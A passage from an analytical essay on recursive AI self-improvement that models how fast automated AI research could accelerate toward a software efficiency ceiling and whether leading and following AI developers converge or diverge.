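Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because a company can use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model, which they think is worth about twice as much as running more copies. Including gains made after the main training run raised it to 4. They then cut it to 3 because experiments would no longer get more compute every year, and then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look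 for easy gains at ever larger scales.

That last cut comes from comparing two estimates of how fast image recognition became more efficient. Training efficiency doubled every 9 months when training runs could grow and every 16 months at a fixed level of capability. Forethought's later note gives 7 and 13 months for language models, which implies nearly the same cut.

Finally, Davidson and Houlden subtracted 0.5 from r because software will be closer to its limits by 2030, so the ceiling affects the model before the simulation starts. They assumed that software is now about 10 orders of magnitude from its limits and will use up three by 2030. That would leave 7, but the simulation's central case starts with 11. If 14 orders remain now, so that 11 remain in 2030, the same adjustment gives a starting r of 1.3.

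Almost every step requires judgement, so the assumed range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. About 60% of that range lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

### How the ceiling lowers r

In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Halfway to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, r is half its starting value.

If r starts at 1.2, with p = 0.3 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, each of the first doublings takes about 3% less time than the one before. The ratio r falls to 1 after 11 × (1 − 1/1.2), or about 1.8, orders of magnitude, and progress slows from there. The loop peaks at only 1.3 times its starting speed. If r starts at 2.4 instead, each of the first doublings takes about 11% less time than the one before, and r stays above 1 for 11 × (1 − 1/2.4), or about 6.4, orders of magnitude. By then the loop runs at about 55 times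 its starting speed.

Turning this into calendar time takes three conversions. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. Epoch AI's figure for training efficiency is 8 or 9 months, which they cut to 6 to allow for gains after the main training run and then halved, because they count software in copies. They also assume that software has supplied half of all AI progress, so a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. And they equate a year of overall progress with a tenfold rise in effective compute, since that is roughly its recent pace. A ceiling 11 orders away is therefore 11 years of progress, or 88 doublings of software. (Converting the 11 orders directly, with two doublings of software for each doubling of training efficiency, gives 73, which changes the figures below only slightly for the first year.)

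The last input is the jump in speed when AI takes over all the research. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Their growth law gives a 15-fold speed-up for this, and surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of 10- to 28-fold. They suspected that weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains by then, so they used a range of 2- to 32-fold with a median of 8. At 8 times the recent pace, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

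The table applies their formula, with that speed-up and p = 0.3, to show how many orders of magnitude the loop gains in its first year.

| Distance to the ceiling | r starts at 0.6 | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 orders | 1.4 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 11 orders | 1.4 | 4.3 | 10.2 |
| 16 orders | 1.5 | 5.1 | 14.6 |

The distance to the ceiling has almost no effect on the first year's progress if r starts below 1, but it almost entirely determines that progress if r starts at 2.4, because the loop then covers most of the distance within the year.

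In the central case, the loop never gets close to the ceiling. It gains 4.3 orders of magnitude in the first year, about 1.4 in the second, and 6.7 over the first five years. Once it has gained 8 of the 11 orders, the next doubling takes about 20 years. By the halfway point, the extra AI researchers have made research about 9,400 times faster, but improvements have become 39,000 times harder to find.

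### What the simulation found

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, each time drawing the speed-up, r, p and the distance to the ceiling at random from their ranges. The loop packed at least three years of overall AI progress into one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years of progress in 18%. It packed the same amounts into four months in 41% and 12% of runs. For scale, they note that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT.

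They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast. It would not be 30 times as fast unless AI changed in some fundamental way, because 30 years of progress in one year would require a limit about 30 orders of magnitude away. They ask readers to trust these estimates to no more than one significant figure.

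The simulation starts on the day AI takes over all the research. In a second version, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before that. Because this version models the easy gains that an earlier deduction had allowed for, Davidson and Houlden raised the median of r to 1.7. They also moved the middle of the ceiling's range out to 14 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year was about the same, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They attribute the rise to the higher starting values.

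### Whether r would fall evenly

No data support the assumption that returns decline evenly as software approaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen while software is still far from the limit, if further gains required enormous experiments, or they might not worsen until the last order of magnitude.

Under the second possibility, r would stay at 1.2 until the loop was one order of magnitude from an 11-order ceiling. Each doubling would take 3.4% less time than the last, and the loop would gain 10 orders in about ten months. If r declined evenly from the same starting values, the loop would gain 4.3 orders in a year, so changing only the assumed shape of the decline more than doubles the central estimate. Returns held up almost to the limit in sorting, but progress towards Shannon's limit was slow and uneven.

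Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also derives an even decline, but by a different route. He compares the boost that an AI improvement gives to later research with the rate at which research gets harder. Progress amplifies itself while the ratio of the two, which is r in the central model, is above 1. Burtsev supposes that research productivity falls as a power of the distance left to an effective limit. If the boost stays constant, the ratio falls in a straight line to zero at that limit. An even decline therefore follows from a simple and natural formula, but Burtsev chose the formula as an illustration and did not fit it to data. He adds that a major scientific advance could push the limit back or change how quickly research gets harder near it.

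The time it takes to go round the loop may also matter more than the shape of the decline. In the case with r = 2.4, software doubles every five hours at its fastest, after about three and a half months. Each improvement would then have to reach the AI researchers within hours, although some improvements help only after the company has trained a new model. For training to keep up with a 55-fold rise in pace, a three-month run would have to shrink to less than two days. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the company uses one extra doubling of software to shorten training runs each time the pace doubles. The chance of three years of progress in one year was 57% with this requirement and 56% without it. Under the same rule, training runs can lengthen again when progress slows, which softens the slowdown.

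Burtsev derives a stricter limit on how fast an extra improvement can multiply, set by the delay in the loop however much research a company does. If his ratio is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, its effect needs at least 23 months to double. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents a related mathematical result: growth cannot become infinite on a definite date unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

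The other parameter, p, depends on how well AI researchers work in parallel. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large numbers of agents solve many problems faster but add little when a problem is hard, and that the gains may level off. Under Davidson and Houlden's formula, a million times as many copies would speed up research about 60-fold. If p were half as large, the same increase would speed it up only 8-fold, and the loop that starts at r = 2.4 would peak at 7 times its initial speed instead of 55.

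### Two conditions instead of one

Davidson and Houlden count every improvement as extra researchers, which implies that enough mediocre AI researchers can always replace an excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks this is implausible. He argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

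Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, treats AI research as a large set of tasks that all have to get done. AI can do a share α of them (unrelated to the α above), and people do the rest. Capability raises that share. Efficiency increases the work each chip does on the tasks AI can already do. He also counts doing those tasks better as efficiency.

If efficiency improves alone, the human tasks become the bottleneck. With L human researchers and unlimited AI labour, research can rise to at most

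L / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At his central value of 0.61 the exponent is 2.56, so automating half the tasks raises research at most 5.9-fold, and automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. If capability improves alone, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, and research never exceeds the total supply of human and AI labour. A lasting acceleration therefore needs both, and each has its own r.

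Tadepalli estimates r for efficiency by dividing the logarithm of its growth (about 2.5-fold a year) by the logarithm of growth in laboratory staff (about 2.4-fold a year), which gives 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. He uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people, which gives an r of 3.45. Both values of r are uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

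Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. In 49% of the draws, both numbers were above 1, the condition he calls an explosion. Only the capability number was above 1 in 37% of draws, and only the efficiency number in 7%. He warns that the 49% is a share of draws, not a probability. The result depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress, and his sources' estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude. An explosion happened in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of that range and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth.

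His model has no ceiling, and adding one changes his answer completely. He defines an explosion as a growth rate that keeps rising as the technology level A grows without limit. Suppose software can never get more than ν<sub>max</sub> units of research out of each chip. For Z chips the growth rate g then obeys

g ≤ δ × (L + ν<sub>max</sub>Z)<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

where δ is a constant. Everything in front of the last term is fixed, so as A grows the right side shrinks towards zero, whatever the values of r. With a ceiling on efficiency, none of the 200,000 draws is an explosion, and neither is a world in which progress speeds up a millionfold before it stops. A ceiling on capability, such as tasks that only people can ever do, has the same effect.

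Only the local version of his definition still holds, in which the growth rate is rising at the present level of technology. That period could be short. If r for efficiency starts at his 1.07 and declines evenly to zero at a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, it falls below 1 after 0.7 orders, a roughly fivefold gain. The minimum computation for a network that holds an expert's knowledge suggested that the computation needed to run a model could fall by only about three orders. With a ceiling that close, growth from efficiency gains stops accelerating after a 1.6-fold improvement. There is more room for improvement if better work on the same task still counts as efficiency, as it does under Tadepalli's definition.

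His model also leaves out compute for experiments. AI never does every task in it, so it describes the approach to full automation, whereas Davidson and Houlden start from full automation.

### Low ceilings and growth spurts

Some parts of a company's software may be near their limits while others are far from them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% of the speed the chip allows, no improvement can more than double its speed. The company's AI systems may still make such improvements quickly, because they can check within minutes whether a new kernel is faster. Finding out whether a new network design is better takes much longer.

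The gains from improving one part can also run out because the other parts have not changed. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step 10 times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and making it 100 times as efficient raises that to 1.98. Training can never become twice as efficient this way, and the feedback weakens long before that limit. At the start, a 1% gain in the second step makes training about 0.5% more efficient, but after the tenfold gain another 1% adds only 0.09%.

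Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, in which the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds for a time and then fails. Another spurt can begin if AI learns to improve the part that holds the rest back. Many low ceilings at different distances would probably make r fall in steps, with quick drops as AI systems finish the easy parts. Someone who measured r during a spurt would overestimate how far the loop could run, and someone who measured it between spurts might wrongly conclude that software had reached its limit.

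### How strong the loop is now

Davidson and Houlden's r applies to a loop in which AI does all the research. It does not measure how strong the feedback is today, while people still direct most of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with Epoch AI's index, which averages many benchmarks. One extra point on the index corresponds to about 15% more effective compute. They estimate that 15% more research yields about 15% more efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That works out to 9% a point, a little over half the required 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect the productivity gain per point to rise,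 since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Their other numbers can be used to estimate roughly how far it would have to rise. Older estimates imply that a point of capability is worth about as much as having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. But AI researchers are only part of what a company spends on research. To reach the 15% threshold, running them would have to take up at least half of the research budget if a point is worth 30% more researchers, and all of it if a point is worth 15% more. Nobody outside the companies knows the present share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share spent on AI researchers may be rising fast from a low base.

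Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He points to OpenAI's records of its own research, in which its models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The length of the longest tasks they completed 80% of the time stayed at about 15 minutes from January to July. The comparable figure for one of Anthropic's models on METR's benchmark tasks was three hours.

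Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ. Staff may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would keep the measured length flat. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks a flat record may not last. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went in about three years from failing to add four-digit numbers to solving a famous open problem.

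METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which suggests a stronger loop. But the finding covers only "well-specified tasks", as quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee. METR also measured that progress on Anthropic's internal index instead of Epoch AI's public one.

If METR's figures are right, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of earlier progress, in which case software would now be improving at about 2.4 times its old pace. That is already within the range of 2 to 32 times that they assumed for fully automated research, although people still supervise the work. Some of the easiest gains may therefore be used up before a software-only loop could begin, and the loop would then start closer to the ceiling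 and with a lower r.

A company cannot tell from a doubled pace of progress whether the feedback loop has become self-sustaining. In Burtsev's model, more compute or staff speeds up progress without changing the ratio that determines whether the loop sustains itself, and a loop that has just passed the threshold looks at first like ordinary fast progress. To tell the difference, the company would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much each improvement speeds up later research and how much harder that research has become.

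## Whether every developer faces the same limit

In the earlier example of two companies with equal chips, the follower caught up because both reached the same ceiling. The argument that real rivals would also end up level, however far ahead one of them had been, has three premises: software efficiency has a ceiling, the ceiling is the same for every developer, and followers can reach it.

Software improvement on fixed hardware must have some ceiling, because a set of chips can run only a finite number of programs. Whether followers can reach it depends on how long they take and what the leader does in the meantime. The remaining questions are whether every developer faces the same ceiling and what "level" means. Both concern only the end state, so one can examine them by imagining that every developer has already improved its software as far as possible.

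In one sense the claim is true by definition. The best program that a given set of chips can run is a matter of mathematics and doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so two companies with identical chips have the same ceiling. A company with more chips of the same kind has a ceiling at least as high, because it could leave the extra chips idle and run the other company's best program.

### Equal efficiency with unequal chips

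If two companies have both reached the ceiling, their software is equally efficient, but a company with ten times as many chips can still train with ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold rise in effective compute as a year of AI progress at the recent pace, so the larger company would stay a year ahead. Twice the chips would give it a lead of less than four months, and a hundred times the chips a lead of two years. The smaller company can close the gap only by getting more chips, because at the ceiling there are no better software ideas left to find.

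This assumes that having ten times the chips helps as much at the software limit as it does now, but it may help more. Based on the slopes from the scaling experiment, an LSTM would need about 25 times as much computation to improve as much as a transformer does with ten times. If the best possible software also gains more from scale than today's software does, ten times the chips would put the larger company more than a year ahead, as people measure progress today.

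The larger company could also have a better model and run more copies of it. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run with ten times the compute produces a network about 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text. Processing each token takes 3.2 times as much computation, so a company with ten times the chips can run about 3.2 times as many copies as its rival.

### The case that small developers catch up

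A year's lead may be worth little if extra compute improves models less and less. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns will bring developers with small budgets close to the performance of the best models.

They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on each training run grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year and from algorithms that become 2.8 times as efficient. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the frontier developer's 14-fold. They start level, at roughly 1e20 FLOP. The error in predicting the next token, for effective compute C, is

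1.7 + 1070 / C<sup>0.155</sup>

where 1.7 stands for the unpredictability of text itself.

The gap between the two errors widens to a peak of 0.20 after about 3.3 years, when the frontier developer is spending 70 times as much as the small developer, and then shrinks. After ten years the frontier developer is spending about 340,000 times as much, but the gap is down to 0.09. By then the small developer's avoidable error is only 0.10, so no rival could beat it by more than that, whatever the rival spent. The timing depends on the formula. With the scaling law OpenAI published in 2020, the peak comes after about ten years.

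Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson get a similar rise and fall when they convert prediction error into scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the frontier developer's advantage lasts longer.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best at any price. But price reflects the cost of running a model, not training it. When they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. The gap in test scores was also widest in 2023 and 2024, earlier than their calculation for training predicts.

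Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson raise the main objections to their own result. In their calculation, models converge because they all learn to predict the same human text, and there is only so much to learn from it. A model that learns by trial and error, or from data that AI systems produce, can go beyond human text, and the researchers are unsure whether their result holds for such models. Models with similar prediction error can also differ greatly in ability. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that cannot add can predict text almost as well as one that can.

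The argument has a further problem when applied to a software ceiling. The small developer catches up because its effective compute keeps growing, but on fixed chips everyone's effective compute stops growing at the ceiling, and the gap stays at whatever size it has reached. By the formula, ten times the compute removes 30% of the avoidable error, which is a gap of about 0.015 at an effective compute of 1e28 FLOP. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude higher, the gap is about 0.0003. By this measure, a distant ceiling would leave unequal rivals closer together than a near one.

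Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also give a formula for how much text an ideal judge would need to see to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The judge would need about 180 tokens for a gap of 0.015 and about 9,000 for a gap of 0.0003. These numbers are only illustrative, because the second case extends the curve far beyond any training run done so far.

### Abilities with a maximum and abilities without one

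Avoidable error can't fall below zero, so the gap in it between two models has to shrink once both are good enough. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same MIT group, proves a general version of this. On any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, a developer whose compute grows more slowly catches up in the long run, as long as both developers' compute keeps growing exponentially. If a measure has no maximum, the gap closes only when the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That double logarithm rises so slowly that each equal step requires squaring the compute, for example going from 1e20 to 1e40 FLOP.

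Two measures of the same ability can fall on opposite sides of this line. Suppose a task has many steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. The larger company has ten times the effective compute, which cuts its error rate by 30% according to the formula above.

| Error per step, smaller and larger company | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
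| 1% and 0.7% | 90.4% and 93.2% | 69 and 99 steps |
| 0.01% and 0.007% | 99.90% and 99.93% | 6,900 and 9,900 steps |

In the second row, someone who needs only ten steps would hardly notice the difference between the companies. But someone who wants the longest possible task done without help would still prefer the larger company, because its model can manage tasks 43% longer in both rows.

The 43% figure is uncertain. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes about 90 times the compute, while the slope of the small transformers in the scaling experiment implies about 2,000 times. By either figure, ten times the compute brings a modest improvement. METR's time horizon suggests a larger gain. Doubling every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold in a year, so if a year of progress is equivalent to ten times the compute, that much compute would let models do tasks seven times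 as long. Some of that growth probably comes from training models to do long tasks, which a formula for predicting text doesn't capture.

Games show the same split. Researchers have found that playing strength in games such as Hex and Connect Four rises as a power of training compute. If strength were proportional to compute, a program with ten times as much would win ten out of eleven games against its rival, however strong both became. But the rival would do just as well against people. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so having the better program doesn't matter for that purpose. The advantage between programs can also disappear once both get close to perfect play.

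A shared ceiling would therefore make unequal companies roughly equal at jobs that only need to be done well enough, such as checking a proof or reading a scan. They would remain unequal at jobs where the result depends on beating someone, such as trading, attacking and defending computer networks, or bidding for a contract that goes to the highest-scoring model. AI research involves both kinds of job, since a theorem needs proving only once, but a company that wants customers to choose its next model has to make it better than its rivals' models.

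Where ability has a maximum, Fogelson and colleagues expect export controls that limit a rival country's supply of chips to delay the rival but not hold it back permanently, provided its hardware and algorithms keep improving. This holds even with secret methods and data, as long as progress that everyone shares doesn't fall to zero. At a software ceiling it does fall to zero, at least for algorithms. A country that could neither buy nor make better chips would then stay behind permanently, and the controls would matter more than they do now.

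### How the ceiling could differ between developers

Even if both companies have access to the same best software, as assumed so far, they may not benefit equally, because the value of software can depend on the size of the training run. The correction behind the Chinchilla rule, for example, saves a much larger share of the compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues, who ran the scaling experiment, infer that past algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute more than those with less.

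A ceiling in orders of magnitude therefore applies to a particular size of run, and a developer with more chips may have a higher ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues treat such gains as equivalent to faster growth in the larger developer's compute, which delays convergence on measures with a maximum but doesn't prevent it. If the number of chips were fixed, the developers would not converge.

Private data could separate even companies with identical chips. Some program that could run on a company's chips contains everything a rival's private records could teach, but by the data processing inequality, the company can't identify that program without seeing the records. Differences in data matter more near the limit than far below it. While software is wasteful, a company can make up for poorer data by learning more from each example, but once every company learns all it can from its data, the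 differences in data remain.

An advantage from private data would last longer if rivals could not collect data that teach the same things. Two hospital chains could train equally good doctors from records of different patients, but no other data would replace a chip manufacturer's records of its own failed experiments. Private data would therefore probably leave companies more unequal in particular industries than in general ability. AI research may be an exception because each company's record of past experiments is private, though a rival with enough compute could repeat the experiments.

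The largest differences between developers could come from a kind of algorithm that only one of them finds. A company that had perfected LSTMs but never heard of transformers would have stopped making progress, and its researchers would reasonably think they had reached the ceiling. Yet by the fitted curves, at 1e28 FLOP it would need nearly a million times more compute to match a company that used transformers. Without a figure like Shannon's limit for comparison, a company can't tell whether it has reached the limit of all software or only of the methods it knows.

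If Byrnes is right that there is an undiscovered learning algorithm that is simple and needs far less compute, one company could find it while the others were stuck at a lower level of performance. Every company would still face the same mathematical limit, but the others would catch up only after finding or copying the algorithm. The first company's products would be better than the old methods could produce, so rivals would know there was something to find and have a reason to resume a search they might otherwise have abandoned.

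### Why rivals are close today

The leading developers are already close together. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Some of those changes may be a company overtaking its own earlier model. Globaia, using the same data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than any Gemini model since February. Claude Fable 5.2 has since passed Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index from Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

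Followers are not far behind either. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

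The true gap may be greater. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cyber skills than the general index shows, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the companies that host open models for private testing may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single figure hides which abilities these models have.

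Similar scores among rival models may not mean that their developers are nearing the same limit. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that eight frontier models from different organisations came within 2.9 percentage points of one another on a measure of how people perceived their responses. The paper suggests that present training methods may share a limit, but it also notes that automated tests still find differences between the models. A score with a maximum will also bunch good models together, even if they could still improve in other ways.

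Three other facts count against a shared software limit today. First, the frontier is still moving fast. By Globaia's count, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen from 122 for GPT-4 to 174. The average gap between open and closed models is small by comparison, at 8 points. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 15% more effective compute per point, that is about a threefold difference, or half an order of magnitude. Two developers could be that close whether they had one order of magnitude left to gain or fifteen.

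The lead also changes too often for every company to have reached the same limit. If they had, the one with the most chips would stay ahead until another bought more.

Finally, models trained with very different amounts of compute have similar scores. In its table for the open-weight comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5e26 FLOP and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6e25. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 about half a year later, having used 5.8e24. The three models scored 147, 150 and 148 on the index, and these differences are within the margin of error. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but Grok 4 appears to have used about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. If both companies' software had been close to the same limit, that much extra compute would have put Grok 4 far ahead. Moonshot's software must have been much more efficient, whether because its methods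 were better or because it trained on the output of other companies' models.

Followers keep up mainly because ideas spread. Researchers publish and change jobs, and anyone can study a rival's product or train on its answers. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. This lends some support to the convergence argument, because a new kind of training spread beyond the company that found it. But it happened while people were doing the research and companies were selling their best models. A company whose AI systems made the discoveries could keep more of them secret, and could choose not to sell the model that made them.

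## How large a lead grows before the limit and whether it lasts

Even if two companies will eventually reach the same limit, one can be far ahead before then. The size of its lead depends on how fast it is improving and how long the other takes to reach the same point.

### Two developers on one curve

Suppose two companies have equal chips and do research equally well, but one starts its software-only loop four months before the other. The follower then repeats everything the leader did, four months later. At any moment, the gap between them is the progress the leader made in the last four months, which is roughly

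gap = leader's speed × lag

At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude of effective compute a year, a four-month lag puts the follower a third of an order behind, or a factor of about two. If the leader's software improves by 3 orders a year, the same lag puts the follower 1 order behind, and at 10 orders a year it puts the follower 3.3 orders behind, or a factor of about 2,000. At the ceiling the leader stops improving, and the follower catches up four months later.

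The gap therefore widens while the leader speeds up and narrows once the leader slows down. To estimate how wide it might get, we can run Davidson and Houlden's formula for Forethought twice, starting the second run four months late. The table uses their central values for everything except the returns to software research (r) and the distance to the ceiling. With those values, the loop starts at 4 orders of magnitude a year.

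| Distance to the ceiling | Largest gap, r starts at 1.2 | Time the gap stays above 1 order | Largest gap, r starts at 2.4 | Time the gap stays above 1 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 orders | 1.5 orders | 6.5 months | 5.0 orders | 6 months |
| 11 orders | 1.7 | 10.5 months | 9.4 | 6 months |
| 16 orders | 1.9 | 13.5 months | 14.0 | 6 months |

When r starts at 1.2, a nearer ceiling makes the largest gap slightly smaller and closes the gap much sooner. With a near ceiling, r falls more with each doubling of software, so the leader slows down earlier. The gap closes long before either company reaches the ceiling. If the ceiling starts 11 orders of magnitude away, then two years into the loop the leader has gained 5.7 orders and has more than 5 to go, but its software is only about twice as efficient as the follower's.

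When r starts at 2.4, the leader covers most of the distance to the ceiling before the follower begins its own rapid advance. The largest gap is then nearly the whole distance, so a nearer ceiling makes it much smaller. The gap lasts just as long, though, because the follower makes the same rapid advance four months later wherever the ceiling is. In practice, the need to retrain models would slow the leader when it is advancing fastest, reducing the gap.

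These figures also depend on r declining evenly. If r stayed at 1.2 until the last order before an 11-order ceiling, the largest gap would be more than 7 orders instead of 1.7.

If each order of magnitude equals a year of recent AI progress, a gap of 1.7 orders would put the follower's AI 1.7 years behind. Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a gap of six orders might give the leader 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If the follower had 30,000 AI researchers, the leader would then have 30 million faster and more capable ones.

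### Followers with less compute

Few rivals have equal chips. In Davidson and Houlden's growth law, compute for experiments is a constant within one company, but it differs between companies. At a given level of software, the speed of progress is proportional to

C<sup>λ(1−α)</sup>

With their values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, the exponent is 0.3. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would improve its software at about half the leader's speed (0.1<sup>0.3</sup> ≈ 0.5).

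That calculation uses the same number of AI researchers for both companies. But AI researchers run on chips too, so a company with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many with equally good software. Including this raises the exponent to 0.6, and the smaller company improves its software at a quarter of the leader's speed.

The *AI 2027* team, which produced a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, asked AI researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of the compute. According to Forethought, they guessed 40% slower. That is close to the half-speed figure, which also assumes the number of researchers stays the same. The survey is a rough check on that figure, and it doesn't test the larger penalty.

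A follower that moves at half speed takes twice as long to reach each point on the leader's curve, so its lag keeps growing. The next table shows how many orders of magnitude each company has gained, assuming that both start on the same day, r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders away.

| Time since the start | Leader | Follower at half speed | Follower at a quarter of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
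| 1 year | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 years | 6.7 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

The follower that progresses at half the leader's speed reaches the leader's first-year level a year late. The gap eventually narrows, but the follower is more than 3 orders of magnitude behind after two years and almost 2 behind after five. A shortage of compute can therefore keep rivals apart for much longer than a late start can. The tenfold difference in chips adds one more order of magnitude to the gap in effective compute.

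A smaller difference in chips slows a company less. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) mentions an estimate that OpenAI has contracted for twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic. By the growth law, a company with half its rival's compute would progress at 81% of the rival's speed, or at 66% if it also ran half as many AI researchers. It would take 15 to 18 months to match its rival's gains from twelve.

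### When ideas reach the follower

The discussion so far has assumed that each company must make every discovery itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, made a mistake about leads that shows how much this assumption matters. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that a leading project could pull away from everyone else even if AI progress was gradual and spread among many projects. All of them would use the public discoveries, but the leader would also have the largest private hoard, which would help it discover more.

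Kokotajlo later found that he had confused a lead in distance with a lead in time. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with two companies that keep all their discoveries secret, as in the two-developer model. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, which he compares to a strong wind pushing both cars, the leader's distance ahead grows only slightly and its lead in time shrinks sharply.

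The same secrets give the leader a shorter lead in time when everyone moves faster. If they are worth one order of magnitude of progress, they put the leader a year ahead when everyone gains one order of magnitude a year. If public discoveries let everyone gain 10 orders of magnitude a year, the follower makes up the same gap in about five weeks.

In a software-only loop, rivals might get little help from the leader's discoveries. The leader's own AI systems would make most of those discoveries inside one company, and Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research does, because people and institutions would still work at their usual pace. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. If a rival needs a year to get a stolen method and put it to use, that is too late to prevent the largest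 gap, which in the central case comes after about seven months.

Many followers also depend on the leader's products. Second Thoughts put Chinese developers about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. It described them as using American models to generate training data and focusing on what those models had shown to be possible. A leader that stopped selling its best model would cut off both kinds of help. That spring, only Anthropic's own engineers could use its strongest model, Mythos, for general work. But a company that needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips may not be able to withhold its best model for long.

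### The case that a short lead is enough

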